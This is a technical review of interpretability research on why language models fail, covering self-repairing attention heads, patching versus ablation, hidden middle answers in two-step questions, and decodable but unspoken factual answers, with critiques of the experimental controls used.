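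Other supposed backup heads hardly respond when the name movers are removed. The effects of heads 10.1, 10.10 and 9.0, three of the four that look most like name movers, change by at most 0.02. Ahmad and colleagues also found slopes close to zero for 10.1 and 10.10, but could not test 9.0 because it is in the same layer as the name movers they varied. The label "backup" is therefore probably too broad for the original eight heads.

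Rushing and Nanda thought that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism, but Ahmad and colleagues propose one, the dose account. Rushing and Nanda also gave rescaling a substantial share, while Ahmad and colleagues find that it explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. The disagreement may come partly from their different interventions. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, which tends to shrink the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues reversed a signal, which need not shrink the stream.

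The two papers propose more similar mechanisms than it first appears, because the component that subtracts 0.7*x* is already a counterweight. But Ahmad and colleagues mostly tested components chosen for their link to words about truth, on a single task. That is too little evidence for a general explanation of the noisy results on ordinary text.

Counterweights also complicate comparisons between failing and succeeding runs. If an upstream fault weakens the main signal, a counterweight that is working correctly will respond, so it will look different in the failing run. Someone searching for differences could easily mistake it for the cause of the failure.

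### Unchanged, or without effect

Finding that a component is unchanged is different from finding that patching it has no effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) makes the distinction exact for a simplified model in which components' contributions add up. In that model, patching a component changes the score by the difference between its contributions in the two runs, while ablating it changes the score by its whole contribution in one run, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other.

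In the small networks, copying an unchanged value between runs had no effect, even where the network relied on that value. Patching can also make a component look decisive when ablation makes it look dispensable. Suppose two heads each add 2 in the succeeding run and −1 in the failing run, and a positive total means a right answer. The totals are 4 and −2. Copying either head's value into the failing run raises the total to 1 and corrects the answer. Removing either head leaves totals of 2 and −1, so neither answer changes, even though neither head backs up the other.

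A component that has no effect when patched may still have changed a great deal, because a backup component or one with an opposing effect can compensate for the change. Neither result rules out the component as a cause of the failure.

Patching and removal can both miss the cause of an error when that cause is a faulty backup. In the earlier example, the main head adds 3, and the backup should add 2 when the main head fails. In the failing run, the main head adds 0 and a fault keeps the backup at 0 too, so the answer is wrong. In the succeeding run, the backup also adds 0, because the main head is working. Patching the backup or removing it from either run therefore changes nothing, even though a working backup would have added 2 and made the failing run's answer right. Removing the main head from the succeeding run could expose the fault, if it is present there too, because the backup would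 still add 0.

Little work has compared real failing and succeeding runs on this task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) did so with 300 sentences. GPT-2 small got 79.7% of them right, a lower score than in the original study, partly because the scoring was stricter and required the first word of the model's answer to be the right name. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the residual stream into many features, few of them active at once. For about 96% of the 24,576 features, the average difference between failing and succeeding runs was under 0.2 standard deviations.

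The feature that differed most responded to the word "keys" and was about 56 times as active in failing runs. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which someone gave "the keys", and on only 19 of the other 255. But removing the feature did not help, and the number of right answers among the 45 fell from three to two.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that the feature goes along with failure but is not enough to cause it at that layer. They may be right, but removing one feature is a weak test here. Nine other features differed between the runs almost as much, and if several of them carry the word "keys", removing one could have little effect. The 96% could also matter, since a feature the model needs may have nearly the same value in every run.

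### What ablating groups adds, and what it costs

Removing several components together can reveal backups and show that a component's role depends on which others are present. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with their values from the sentence with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 3.68, compared with 4.75 when they replaced only the circuit's 26 heads. Replacing all the heads caused the smaller drop on 860 of 1,000 sentence pairs.

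Both sentences end in "to", and all other information reaches that last position through attention heads. Replacing every head therefore has to reproduce the output for the sentence with unrelated names, where neither "Mary" nor "John" should be much more likely than the other. Replacing only the circuit leaves 118 heads that still process the original sentence, and without the circuit they favour "John" on average. The contribution of these heads can't be described by a single number, because removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is gone.

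Removing heads in groups is also a harder test of a proposed circuit. If the circuit is complete, it and the full model should perform similarly after the same heads are removed from both. Wang and colleagues tried random groups and whole head types, and their circuit passed. Then they built up groups one head at a time, choosing each head to make the mismatch as large as possible. The worst mismatch was 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Most of these groups mixed heads of several types and had no obvious interpretation.

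A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Gong and colleagues avoid this search when one important group of heads is already known. They measure the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once with the known group present and once with it removed, and rank the heads by how much larger the effect is without the group. With the three name movers as the known group and 141 other heads, the method takes 284 evaluations of the model on the test prompts.

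The method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But this result depends on starting from the name movers. When Gong and colleagues started from 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them, the figure dropped to 40%, slightly worse than guessing. On other mechanisms, the predicted ranking agreed only weakly with measured repair (average rank correlation 0.12).

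Ablation can also put the model in a state unlike that of any real failure. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the value name mover 9.6 takes when a researcher replaces its output with an average. For 40% of their prompt pairs, this value lay outside the range between the head's natural values on the two prompts. For name mover 9.9, the figure was 8%. A backup head that responds to such a value may not respond to the smaller disturbance in an ordinary failing run.

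## Two-step questions whose first step succeeds

To complete the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a language model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, and then recall that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon is a hidden middle answer because the question doesn't name him and the model has to answer without writing out its reasoning. Models often get such questions wrong even though they can recall each fact separately. If the middle answer is present in those failing runs, then by the elimination argument the fault is in the second step.

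Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that, without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of a set of two-step questions correctly and Claude Opus 4 answered 31%. But most of the work on internal signals used smaller open models.

### Finding the middle answer

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 two-step questions and tested six models on them, after removing the questions each model could answer by a shortcut. If a model completes "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", its answer to the full question is poor evidence that it combined two facts.

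Biran and colleagues counted a run as a failure only if the model could complete both "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is", which rules out single-fact errors. For successes, they checked the first fact and the full question, but not the second fact.

They looked for the middle answer with Patchscopes, a method that uses the model itself to put an internal state into words. They saved the residual stream at the end of "Imagine" after a given layer. Then they ran a second prompt, which lists short descriptions such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East" and ends in a placeholder, "x". They replaced the state at "x" with the saved one and let the model continue. If the model wrote about John Lennon, they counted the saved state as containing him.

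This test is lenient because Biran and colleagues inserted each saved state at every layer of the second run, sampled three continuations each time, and required only one hit. In a 32-layer model, each saved state gets 96 attempts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Layer-Order Inversion* that Patchscopes text from shallow layers is noisy and can match the right name by accident.

The second run also continues to process the inserted state. A saved state that holds only "performer of Imagine" might become "John Lennon" in the layers after the insertion. An early hit therefore shows that the model can get from that state to Lennon, but not that it had already done so when the state was saved.

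### The same rate at a different depth

The table shows the share of runs in which Patchscopes found the middle answer at the end of "Imagine", and the average layer at which that answer first appeared. The intervals use the same approximation as those in the table for the list-counting study.

| Model | Found, succeeding runs | Found, failing runs | Difference, with 90% interval (points) | Mean layer, succeeding | Mean layer, failing |
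|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 15 (9 to 21) | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 1 (−4 to 6) | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 0 (−6 to 6) | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 6 (1 to 11) | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | −3 (−10 to 4) | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 12 (5 to 19) | 5.0 | 6.3 |

In LLaMA 3 8B, the middle answer is equally common in failing and succeeding runs, but it appears three layers later in the failing ones. In LLaMA 2 7B, how often it appears differs clearly between failing and succeeding runs, but the layer where it appears barely differs. LLaMA 2 13B shows little difference in either. Whether the signal counts as unchanged therefore depends on the model and on whether the researcher measures how often the middle answer appears or at which layer.

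The two observed rates for LLaMA 3 8B are equal, but the interval for their difference is slightly too wide to establish equality within a margin of five percentage points. None of the other models passes this test either.

Biran and colleagues conclude that the first step generally finishes later in failing runs. That is true of four of the six models, though the gap in LLaMA 2 7B is only 0.2 layers. The averages could reflect either a general delay or a small group of unusual failures. In LLaMA 3 8B, where the average is layer 8.9 for successful runs and 11.9 for failing runs, every failing run could be about three layers late. Alternatively, six out of seven could be on time, with the seventh reaching the middle answer only at layer 30, since (6 × 8.9 + 30) / 7 is also 11.9.

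Patchscopes also found no middle answer in 54% of the runs where LLaMA 3 8B succeeded. Either Patchscopes often misses a middle answer that is present, or the model can reach a final answer such as "Yoko Ono" some other way. Failing to find a middle answer in a failing run is therefore weak evidence that the first step failed.

A second measurement strengthens the case for timing. Biran and colleagues looked for the layer at which information first moves from "Imagine" to the last word, "is". They blocked attention between the two positions, seven layers at a time, and also looked for the middle answer at the last word. In LLaMA 3 8B's successful runs, the middle answer appears at layer 8.9 on average and the first sign of transfer at 10.2. In failed runs, the first sign of transfer comes at layer 7.5, before the middle answer appears at 11.9. In these runs, the model seems to pass information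 on before it has identified the performer.

That is a plausible way for a correct first step to end in a wrong answer, but two things weaken the case for it. In failing runs, any change in the output counted as a sign of transfer, even a change from one wrong answer to another. LLaMA 2 13B also shows no such reversal. Its middle answer appears at about layer 7 or 8 in both succeeding and failing runs, and the first sign of transfer comes later, at layer 15.5 in succeeding runs and 17.0 in failing ones.

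Liu and colleagues give another reason not to assume that a model computes answers in the order they become readable. On four-step questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer was readable at the last word from layer 4.2 on average, before the first middle answer was readable at its own position (layer 5.6). They did not see this on two-step questions.

### Back-patching

If the middle answer appears only in a late layer, the remaining layers may not store the fact needed for the second step, even though earlier layers do. Biran and colleagues tested this by back-patching. They saved a state from a later layer, say 20, ran the same question again, and inserted the state at the same word in an earlier layer, say 8. The saved state then passes through layers 9 to 20 a second time. Because the state comes from the model's own run on the same question, the patch adds processing but no outside information.

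At least one back-patch at "Imagine" produced the right answer for 66% of Pythia 6.9B's failures. Across the six models and two positions, this figure ranged from 32% to 66%.

These are counts of the best result from many attempts. A 32-layer model has 496 ways to choose a later source layer and an earlier target layer, and one success was enough. Suppose that a patch had a 0.2% chance of producing the right answer by luck, and that the attempts were independent. The chance of at least one success would be

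1 − 0.998⁴⁹⁶ ≈ 0.63

Real patches at neighbouring layers have similar effects and so aren't independent, which means this calculation doesn't estimate how much luck contributed to the experiment's result. But it shows why 66% means little without a control. Luck is plausible here because many failures may have been near misses. In Pythia 6.9B, Patchscopes found the right final answer at the last word in 65% of failing runs, so a fairly arbitrary disturbance might sometimes be enough to make the model output it.

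The paper's only check is that back-patching kept the successful runs at 100%. This check used the same rule, so a run passed if just one of the hundreds of patches left its right answer intact, and a patch between neighbouring layers will often change very little. Biran and colleagues didn't try random states or states from unrelated questions.

Other researchers have used controls of this kind. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) repeats successful patches with states of the same size that point in increasingly random directions. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) requires a patch to outperform both a patch from a mismatched donor run and a patch at randomly chosen attention heads. For back-patching, the natural control would be to run all 496 layer pairs with a state from an unrelated question and count the best result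 in the same way.

Another remedy is to choose the layers in advance. *Auto-Patching* (Jan, Tahory and colleagues, 2025) always copied from layer 15 to layer 8 of LLaMA 2 7B and used a classifier to choose which words to patch. Accuracy on 1,024 two-step questions rose from 18.5% to 23.6%, compared with 27.4% when the model wrote out its reasoning. This gain is much smaller than the 41–42% of failures that Biran and colleagues could repair in the same model, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Jan and colleagues did not select questions for which the model knew both facts, and their figure subtracts any right answers that the patches broke.

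Even if back-patching succeeded in a well-controlled test, that would not show that the second step was at fault, because back-patching at "Imagine" also gives the model more layers to finish the *first* step. Biran and colleagues give this as the reason early source layers worked well there.

### A signal that is weak or goes undelivered

*CaKE* (Yao, Fang et al., 2025) uses the same questions but divides the failures into two groups. Suppose a model knows that Dostoyevsky was a citizen of Russia and that Moscow is the capital of Russia, but can't name the capital of the country he was a citizen of. The failure is "inconsistent" if the model can answer another two-step question whose first step also gives Russia and whose second asks for its capital, and "incorrect" if it fails every such question. The results below are for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

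| What Patchscopes found | Succeeding runs | "Inconsistent" failures | "Incorrect" failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle answer, end of the first step | 63.1% | 75.2% | 48.7% |
| Middle answer, last word | 67.8% | 59.8% | 17.7% |
| Second relation ("capital"), last word | 66.9% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Final answer, last word | 56.5% | 22.7% | 18.3% |

In the first row, the middle answer is more common in one group of failures than in successes and less common in the other group. These differences nearly cancel when the groups, of 1,032 and 1,240 failures, are combined. The combined rate is about 61%, close to the 63% for successes, so a researcher who compared only failures with successes would probably call the middle answer unchanged. The differences don't cancel in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, where the combined rate is about 60% against 71% for successes.

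Yao and colleagues propose a different cause for each group. In the "incorrect" failures, the middle answer rarely reaches the last word, where the model needs it for the second step. In the "inconsistent" failures, it usually does, but they suspect the signal is too weak to trigger the second step.

They do have evidence that the model uses the middle answer at the last word. In a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, they replaced "France" with "China" at that word, which should change the answer to the renminbi. Such replacements worked 85% of the time in Llama and 97% in Qwen.

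One experiment tested the two proposed causes by comparing back-patching with copying the state from the end of the first step directly to the last word. Back-patching worked better on the "inconsistent" failures, and direct copying usually worked better on the "incorrect" ones. This difference fits the proposed causes and is harder to attribute to chance than a single success rate.

There is less evidence for a weak signal than for failed delivery. Patchscopes records whether a name appears but doesn't measure the strength of the signal behind it, and back-patching changes both a state's strength and where it enters the network. A more direct test would be to strengthen the middle answer at the last word without moving it to another layer.

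In the "incorrect" failures, the second relation is also much harder to find at the last word, although it comes from a different part of the question. A problem delivering the middle answer therefore can't fully explain these failures either.

### A middle answer that gets in the way

The first step can also succeed in a way that harms the second. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) tested LLaMA 2 7B on 568 prompts like "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the right answer is Leopold. It compared how the model ranked three names: the right answer, the middle answer (Mozart's mother, Maria) and the answer to a misreading (Mozart's own spouse, Constanze). The right answer ranked first in 52.3% of cases and the middle answer in 42.4%.

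A transformer's state at one word can't depend on later words, so the state at "mother" is the same here as in "Mozart's mother is", where the model should say "Maria" next. Late layers copy information from "mother" to the end of the prompt. According to Yu and colleagues, the copied information supports "Leopold" a little, because a few remaining layers can still look up Maria's spouse, but it supports "Maria" more.

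Suppose "Leopold" starts with a lead of 1.5, and each unit of copying adds 2 to the score for "Maria" and 1 to the score for "Leopold". After one unit, "Leopold" wins by 2.5 to 2. After two units, "Maria" wins by 4 to 3.5. The middle answer is correct both times, but the model fails in the second case because the middle answer's signal is too strong. Yao and colleagues' remedy of strengthening the signal would make this kind of failure worse.

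Yu and colleagues found that the word "mother" had more influence in failing runs than in successful ones, as this explanation predicts. But their method traces support for whichever name the model outputs. In failing runs that name is "Maria", which the state at "mother" already supports, so some of the difference would appear even if the explanation were wrong.

The word order may matter too. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model processes "spouse" before "Imagine", so it may be less likely to prepare the middle answer as its next word.

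### A middle answer in the wrong form

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the individual facts and could combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately, four models, including GPT-4o, did no better than chance.

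Balesni and colleagues suggest that the middle answer has the wrong form. Training on the first fact teaches the model to produce an internal state that makes it say "Hay", and training on the second teaches it to look up a birthplace when it reads "Hay". Nothing in this training makes the state that leads to saying the name resemble the state that comes from reading it. A probe or Patchscopes could then find Hay in the failing run even though the second step can't use her name in that form.

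They offer this as speculation, but they also have evidence that lookup order alone doesn't explain the failures. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to store the first facts in layers 0 to 12 and the second facts in layers 12 to 24, so that the two lookups could happen in the right order, but the model still failed. They add that if facts were spread evenly over the layers and order were the only obstacle, the model should have answered about half of the questions correctly without this training.

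The models did better when one fact was real. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama could sometimes say who created that person's favourite language. It got about 20% of such questions right. Balesni and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### A small model that shares its first step

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts, each linking one entity to another by a relation. The model learned 95% of these facts both alone and in two-step questions, and the other 5% only alone. Its accuracy on new two-step questions depended almost entirely on the second fact.

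| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| practised in two-step questions | practised | about 100% |
| learned only alone | practised | over 80% |
| practised | learned only alone | near zero |
| learned only alone | learned only alone | near zero |

The second row may help with the Scala puzzle, because in both cases the first fact was new and the model already knew the second from its original training. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a failure like that in the last two rows. For a held-out set of people, the model could name someone's friend and give that friend's birthday, but it almost never gave the birthday when asked for it in one step.

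Zhang and colleagues argue explicitly by elimination that, because the first step works, the problem "must reside in the second-hop computation". They had found that the middle answer is readable by layer 5. Replacing its state with one for the same entity from a different fact usually still gave the right answer, but replacing it with noise lowered accuracy, so the model uses that state.

The design of the questions supports an even stronger argument, because each question gives an entity, then a first relation, then a second relation. If two questions differ only in the second relation, one practised and one not, everything the model computes before reading that relation is identical in both runs, at every layer. The middle answer is therefore present at the same depth, with the same strength and in the same form, yet only one run ends in the right answer. The difference between the runs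 must arise when the model reads the second relation or later.

Zhang and colleagues blocked attention in three layers at a time. For single facts, blocking attention to the entity did little harm in layers 6 to 8 but a lot in lower layers. For two-step questions, blocking attention to the middle answer in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy almost to zero. So the model looks up single facts in its lower layers but has to perform the second step of a two-step question in its upper ones. When a fact appears in training only on its own, the upper layers only have to turn a finished answer into an output, so they never learn to look that fact up.

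Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation, that what the upper layers learned does not match what the second step requires. They tested it by training layers 6 to 8 on the unpractised facts, using internal states instead of words as input. This substantially improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong, although the extra training included no two-step examples.

In a second repair, Zhang and colleagues made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so that the same weights process both the input words and the model's middle answer. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was unpractised, and to 84% when both were. The middle answer also became more similar to the internal state that the entity's name produces when it appears in the input. Their similarity rose from about 0 to 0.81, where 1 means the same direction.

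The original form of the middle answer was therefore part of the problem, as Balesni and colleagues suspected, even though it was the same in the failing and succeeding runs. It resembles the constant *m* in the weak-signal network. A comparison of the two runs correctly points to the second step, but it can't show that changing the first step's output would also fix the failure.

The weight-sharing repair also worked on natural-language facts, with accuracies of 62% to 79% on the two kinds of question that the model had failed. That makes it a promising design, but it doesn't show why large pretrained models fail. Yao and colleagues' data suggest that the mismatch explains only some of those failures. In the "inconsistent" group, which makes up 45% of Llama's failures, the model can evidently look up the second fact from a hidden middle answer, because it does so in another question. The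 mismatch is a more plausible explanation for the other 55%, where the model fails every two-step question that needs the second fact.

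## Factual questions whose right answer can be decoded from a wrong run

A language model can also miss a question that requires only one fact, even when the right answer can be decoded from its middle layers. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied such failures on PopQA, a collection of short factual questions. They put 500 questions to each of eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the models answered 14% to 28% correctly.

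### Reading an answer and writing it

Ruscio and Thompson look only at the first token of the answer and measure two things in each run. The first, "read", is whether a decoding method can pick out the right token in the middle of the model. They take the token's highest score at any layer between 40% and 90% of the way through the model and compare it with the highest scores of up to eight decoys. The decoys are the first tokens of other answers to the same kind of question. For a question about where Schubert was born, they come from other people's birthplaces, so a state that indicates only "some city" should not pass.

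The second measure, "write", is whether the model's final output ranks the right token first among all tokens that contain a letter or digit. This depends on the final margin:

final margin = logit of the right token − logit of its strongest rival

A right answer can be readable and still have a negative margin, because the two measures use different layers and different competitors. For example, "Vienna" might beat eight decoys in a middle layer but lose at the output to "Berlin", which was not one of the decoys.

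A token's logit depends on how far the final state extends along that token's output vector. Ruscio and Thompson call this distance the answer support when the token is the right answer. Suppose the state has two numbers, and the output vectors are (1, 0) for the right answer, "Vienna", and (0.6, 0.8) for "Berlin". Both vectors have length 1, so support and logit are equal. If the final state is (3, 2), the logit is 3 for "Vienna" and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 for "Berlin". The margin is 3 − 3.4 = −0.4, so the model answers "Berlin".

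A run counts as a failure here if the expected first token does not come first, even if the answer is acceptable. By this definition, 358 of the 500 Llama 3.1 8B runs failed, but about 16 of those ended in an acceptable answer that starts with a different token.

### Three readers that disagree

Ruscio and Thompson used three readers: the logit lens, a tuned lens, and a probe trained to tell right answers from decoys. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe with randomly chosen answers labeled as right.

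| Reader | Share of failures in which it could read the right token |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% |
| Tuned lens | 33–43% |
| Trained probe | 27–31% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 10–15% |
| All three real readers at once | 10–16% |

The control probe does about as well as guessing among nine candidates, which would succeed 11% of the time. The trained probe beats the control probe by 14 to 21 percentage points in every model. Some failing runs therefore contain information about the right answer, but each reader misses the answer in more than half of the failures.

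The three decoding methods also succeed on different failures. The published rates and overlaps for Llama 3.1 8B imply that, of 358 failures, the logit lens decodes the right token in 129, the tuned lens in 152 and the probe in 108. All three succeed in 48 failures, and at least one succeeds in 211. The share of failures with a decodable answer is therefore 13% if all three methods must succeed and 59% if any one is enough, although the looser rule also allows three chances for a lucky match.

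The probe cannot decode 76 of the 129 answers that the lens can. This is a serious problem for anyone diagnosing single failures, because for those 76 questions, whether the middle layers seem to have found the answer depends on which tool the researcher used.

These percentages cover only failed runs, and an elimination argument also requires the figures for successful runs. In their work on sums, Brauer and colleagues compared the two and found that, on most tasks, intermediate values were readable about as often in failed runs as in successful ones (within 7 points).

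### Raising the support for the right answer

Ruscio and Thompson then changed the final state. In each failing run, they set the answer support to its median among the model's own successes and left the rest of the state alone. If that median is 6 in the example with two cities, the edit has these effects on two failing runs:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | (3, 2) | (3, 4) |
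| Scores for "Vienna" and "Berlin" | 3 and 3.4 | 3 and 5 |
| State after the edit | (6, 2) | (6, 4) |
| Scores after the edit | 6 and 5.2 | 6 and 6.8 |

The edit also raises "Berlin", because the two output vectors point partly in the same direction. In the second run "Berlin" stays ahead, which could have been calculated without making the edit. Across the eight models, the same calculation predicted that the original wrong token would stay ahead in 7% to 16% of failures, and none of those recovered. Because the prediction follows from arithmetic, its success confirms that the experiment worked as intended but adds no new information about the errors.

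The edit made the right first token win in 83% to 92% of failures. A push of the same size in a random direction did so in under 1%, and setting the rival's support to the level typical of successful runs did so in 3% to 8%. The edit worked less well in the smaller models of Qwen3, a newer family, where it recovered 47% of failures at 0.6 billion parameters and 85% at 14 billion.

An earlier version of the study reported that raising the answer support almost never helped Qwen2.5 3B, but the corrected figure is 91%. The earlier code applied the model's final rescaling twice, and the states it produced gave the model's own top token only 16% of the time, compared with 98% after the correction. Ruscio and Thompson also changed their prompts, so the bug may not explain the whole difference. A reading of the final state that can't reproduce the model's output is wrong, and checking this takes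 only a few runs.

### Why the edit does not locate the error

High recovery rates give little information about where these errors began. The edit adds the right answer's own output vector to the state, so whoever makes it must already know the answer. It would work equally well for a fact the model had never encountered. In the example, "Vienna" might have a support of only 3 because the model never learned where Schubert was born, because a middle layer lost the information, or because a late layer failed to build on it. Setting the support to 6 has the same effect in all three cases. A big enough push toward "Madrid" would also make the model say "Madrid", but that wouldn't show that the model had nearly given that answer by itself.

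The next token depends only on the final state at the answer position, so repairing that state can fix an error wherever it arose. Ruscio and Thompson claim only that enough support for the answer is sufficient to make the right token rank first.

The edit recovered 74% to 90% of readable failures, depending on the reader and the model, which is slightly less than for failures overall. If readable answers were nearly written, they should have been easier to recover. Ruscio and Thompson also paired each failure that was readable with the logit lens with an unreadable one that had a similar final margin. The readable failures recovered less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 points, although the interval for the difference excluded zero in only five.

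Stronger rival tokens in readable failures could produce this result. Suppose the right token and its rival score 5 and 7 in a readable failure, and 3 and 5 in an unreadable one. Both margins are −2, but raising the right token's score to 6 repairs only the unreadable failure (ignoring the small effect on the rival). The Qwen3 data fit only half of this explanation, because at similar margins the right token had more support in readable failures but its rival's support showed no clear difference. Alternatively, the readable tokens may tend to have shorter output vectors, so the same support would give them a lower logit.

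One influence on these errors may be the same in every run. Ruscio and Thompson averaged the final states over all 500 questions and applied the output map to the average. The resulting scores were higher for the wrong token than the right one in 67% to 82% of failures, and they tended to be higher for common tokens. Comparing failing with succeeding runs could not reveal such a constant bias, just as it could not reveal the weak constant in the small network. But some bias toward the wrong tokens is expected, because they were selected for this comparison by having outscored the right ones. Removing the direction associated with frequency recovered only 2% to 5% of failures, so a general bias toward common words can't be the main obstacle.

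### The first token and the rest of the answer

When Ruscio and Thompson applied the edit during generation, the right first token appeared about as often as predicted, but only 31% to 38% of the full answers were correct. The models generated the rest of each answer without further edits, and several names can begin with the same token.

A different paper with the same main title, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), supplied the correct first token as text instead of editing the internal state. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in 16 models. Sok and colleagues point out that the first token can also help with guessing. Someone told that the 1900 Olympics took place in a city starting with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the answer.

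To separate knowledge from hints, one experiment gave four models the start of a right answer and the start of a wrong answer to the same question. The two answers were of the same type, their starts had similar probabilities beforehand, and the right one was not among the model's own leading candidates. The models continued the right start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the models sometimes recognize answers they don't produce, but the effect is modest and doesn't show which internal stage failed.

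### One fact in two formats

The most informative comparison in Ruscio and Thompson's study is between two runs on the same question. They wrote each question in four formats. One begins with an instruction to give a short answer and ends in "Answer:", while another ends in "The answer is". They then looked for questions that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. Both runs have the same fact, the same right answer and the same frequency of the answer's tokens, which removes most of the differences that complicate comparisons between separate questions.

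For each pair, the researchers copied the successful run's residual stream at the last position, three quarters of the way through the model, into the failing run at the same depth. The remaining layers then ran as usual. The right first token ranked highest in 56% to 89% of the failing runs. When the copied residual stream came from a successful run on a different question, the figure was 0% to 12%.

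The two runs must already have differed at this point in a way that affected the answer, because copying equal states would have changed nothing. The late layers could produce the right token, since they did so when they received the successful state. Someone who decoded the right answer from the middle of a failing run and blamed the late layers would have overlooked this earlier difference. The right answer may have been present in both runs but with less support in the failing one, which a pass-or-fail comparison with decoys wouldn't show.

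This argument has a gap because the readable fractions come from all failures rather than from these pairs, and the readers are applied to layers as far as 90% of the way through the model. Some of the successful readings may therefore come from the late layers.

The pairs are also few, with only 18 to 45 found per model among 500 questions. They are unusual because the model could evidently retrieve the fact in each pair, since it did so in another format. In many of the other failures, the model may simply lack the fact.

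Three quarters of the way through a successful run, the donor state may already contain the finished answer, so copying it would be much like the edit that adds the answer directly. A donor from a different question would carry that question's answer, so it is expected to fail. This control rules out the possibility that a state from any successful run would help, but it doesn't show whether the failing run lacked the fact or only the right query to retrieve it.

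Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, describe a model that had learned facts but could not retrieve them when the prompt was worded differently. They trained a small model on the capitals of invented countries, always in sentences like "The capital of X is Y". The model could complete that sentence, but it never gave the right capital after "- Capital of X:". Replacing its internal state just before the answer with the state from the successful wording raised accuracy on the failed wording from 0% to 96.3%.

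In Jang and colleagues' experiment, unlike Ruscio and Thompson's, much of what the state lacked did not depend on the particular fact. Adding one fixed direction to the state raised accuracy to 92.1%, and a direction computed from questions about birth years worked nearly as well (91.0%). The results may differ because Jang and colleagues changed the state after it specified the kind of request but before it contained an answer.

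Ruscio and Thompson tried narrower transfers as well, replacing only certain outputs at the last position with those of the successful run.

| Outputs replaced | Donor on the same fact | Donor on a different fact |
|---|---|---|
| Late MLPs | 50–90% | 0–10% |
| Late attention | 24–64% | 0–36% |
| Middle layers, attention and MLPs | 39–74% | not reported |
| Early layers, attention and MLPs | 21–45% | not reported |

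Replacing the late MLPs' outputs repairs the error effectively, but those outputs differ between runs only because their inputs differ, so the late MLPs may not be the source of the error. The results for middle and early layers are consistent with a difference that begins well before the late layers.

Some failures may be about format. In Llama 3.2 3B, replacing late attention outputs with those from a donor run repaired 35.5% of the failing runs, whether or not the donor was about the same fact. A donor about another fact can't supply the missing answer, but it may supply something about how to respond, or the replacement may just remove a harmful output. This evidence is weak because it comes from only 31 pairs.

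There is also some evidence that the readable signal reaches the output. In 60 readable failures per model, Ruscio and Thompson removed the right token's direction at the layer where the lens read it best. The final margin fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while removing an equal amount in a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. But the lens and the output map read a token along the same direction, so removing that direction should lower the token's final score even if no later component used it. Ruscio and Thompson also consider these results provisional, because their code matched runs by question text and a few questions occur more than once. The Qwen3 experiments fixed this and gave similar results.

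### Other wrong answers with readable information

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had already noticed this sort of gap in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*. They gave models lists of 100 keys with their values and asked for the value of one key. Probes could find the position of the right entry almost perfectly, even when the model answered wrongly. Lu and colleagues called this "know but don't tell".

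They did not intervene on the models' internal states, and they note that locating an entry is different from being able to quote it. The values were long random identifiers, so a model could find the right entry and still copy one character wrong. In a related task with up to 50 documents, probe accuracy peaked at later layers for the document positions where models answered less accurately. Comparing only the best layer's accuracy would have hidden this difference.

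In the main task of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (February 2026), the prompt assigns one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, with long stretches of filler after each, and then asks for KEY1. In the easiest version, a probe on the last layer of Qwen2.5 3B could recover the right word on 74% of wrong trials, compared with 8% at the middle layer. On three harder versions, the last-layer figure fell to 39%, 35% and 12%. At the position where the model answers, the right word becomes readable only in late layers, so these failures don't fit a simple account in which later layers lose an early signal.

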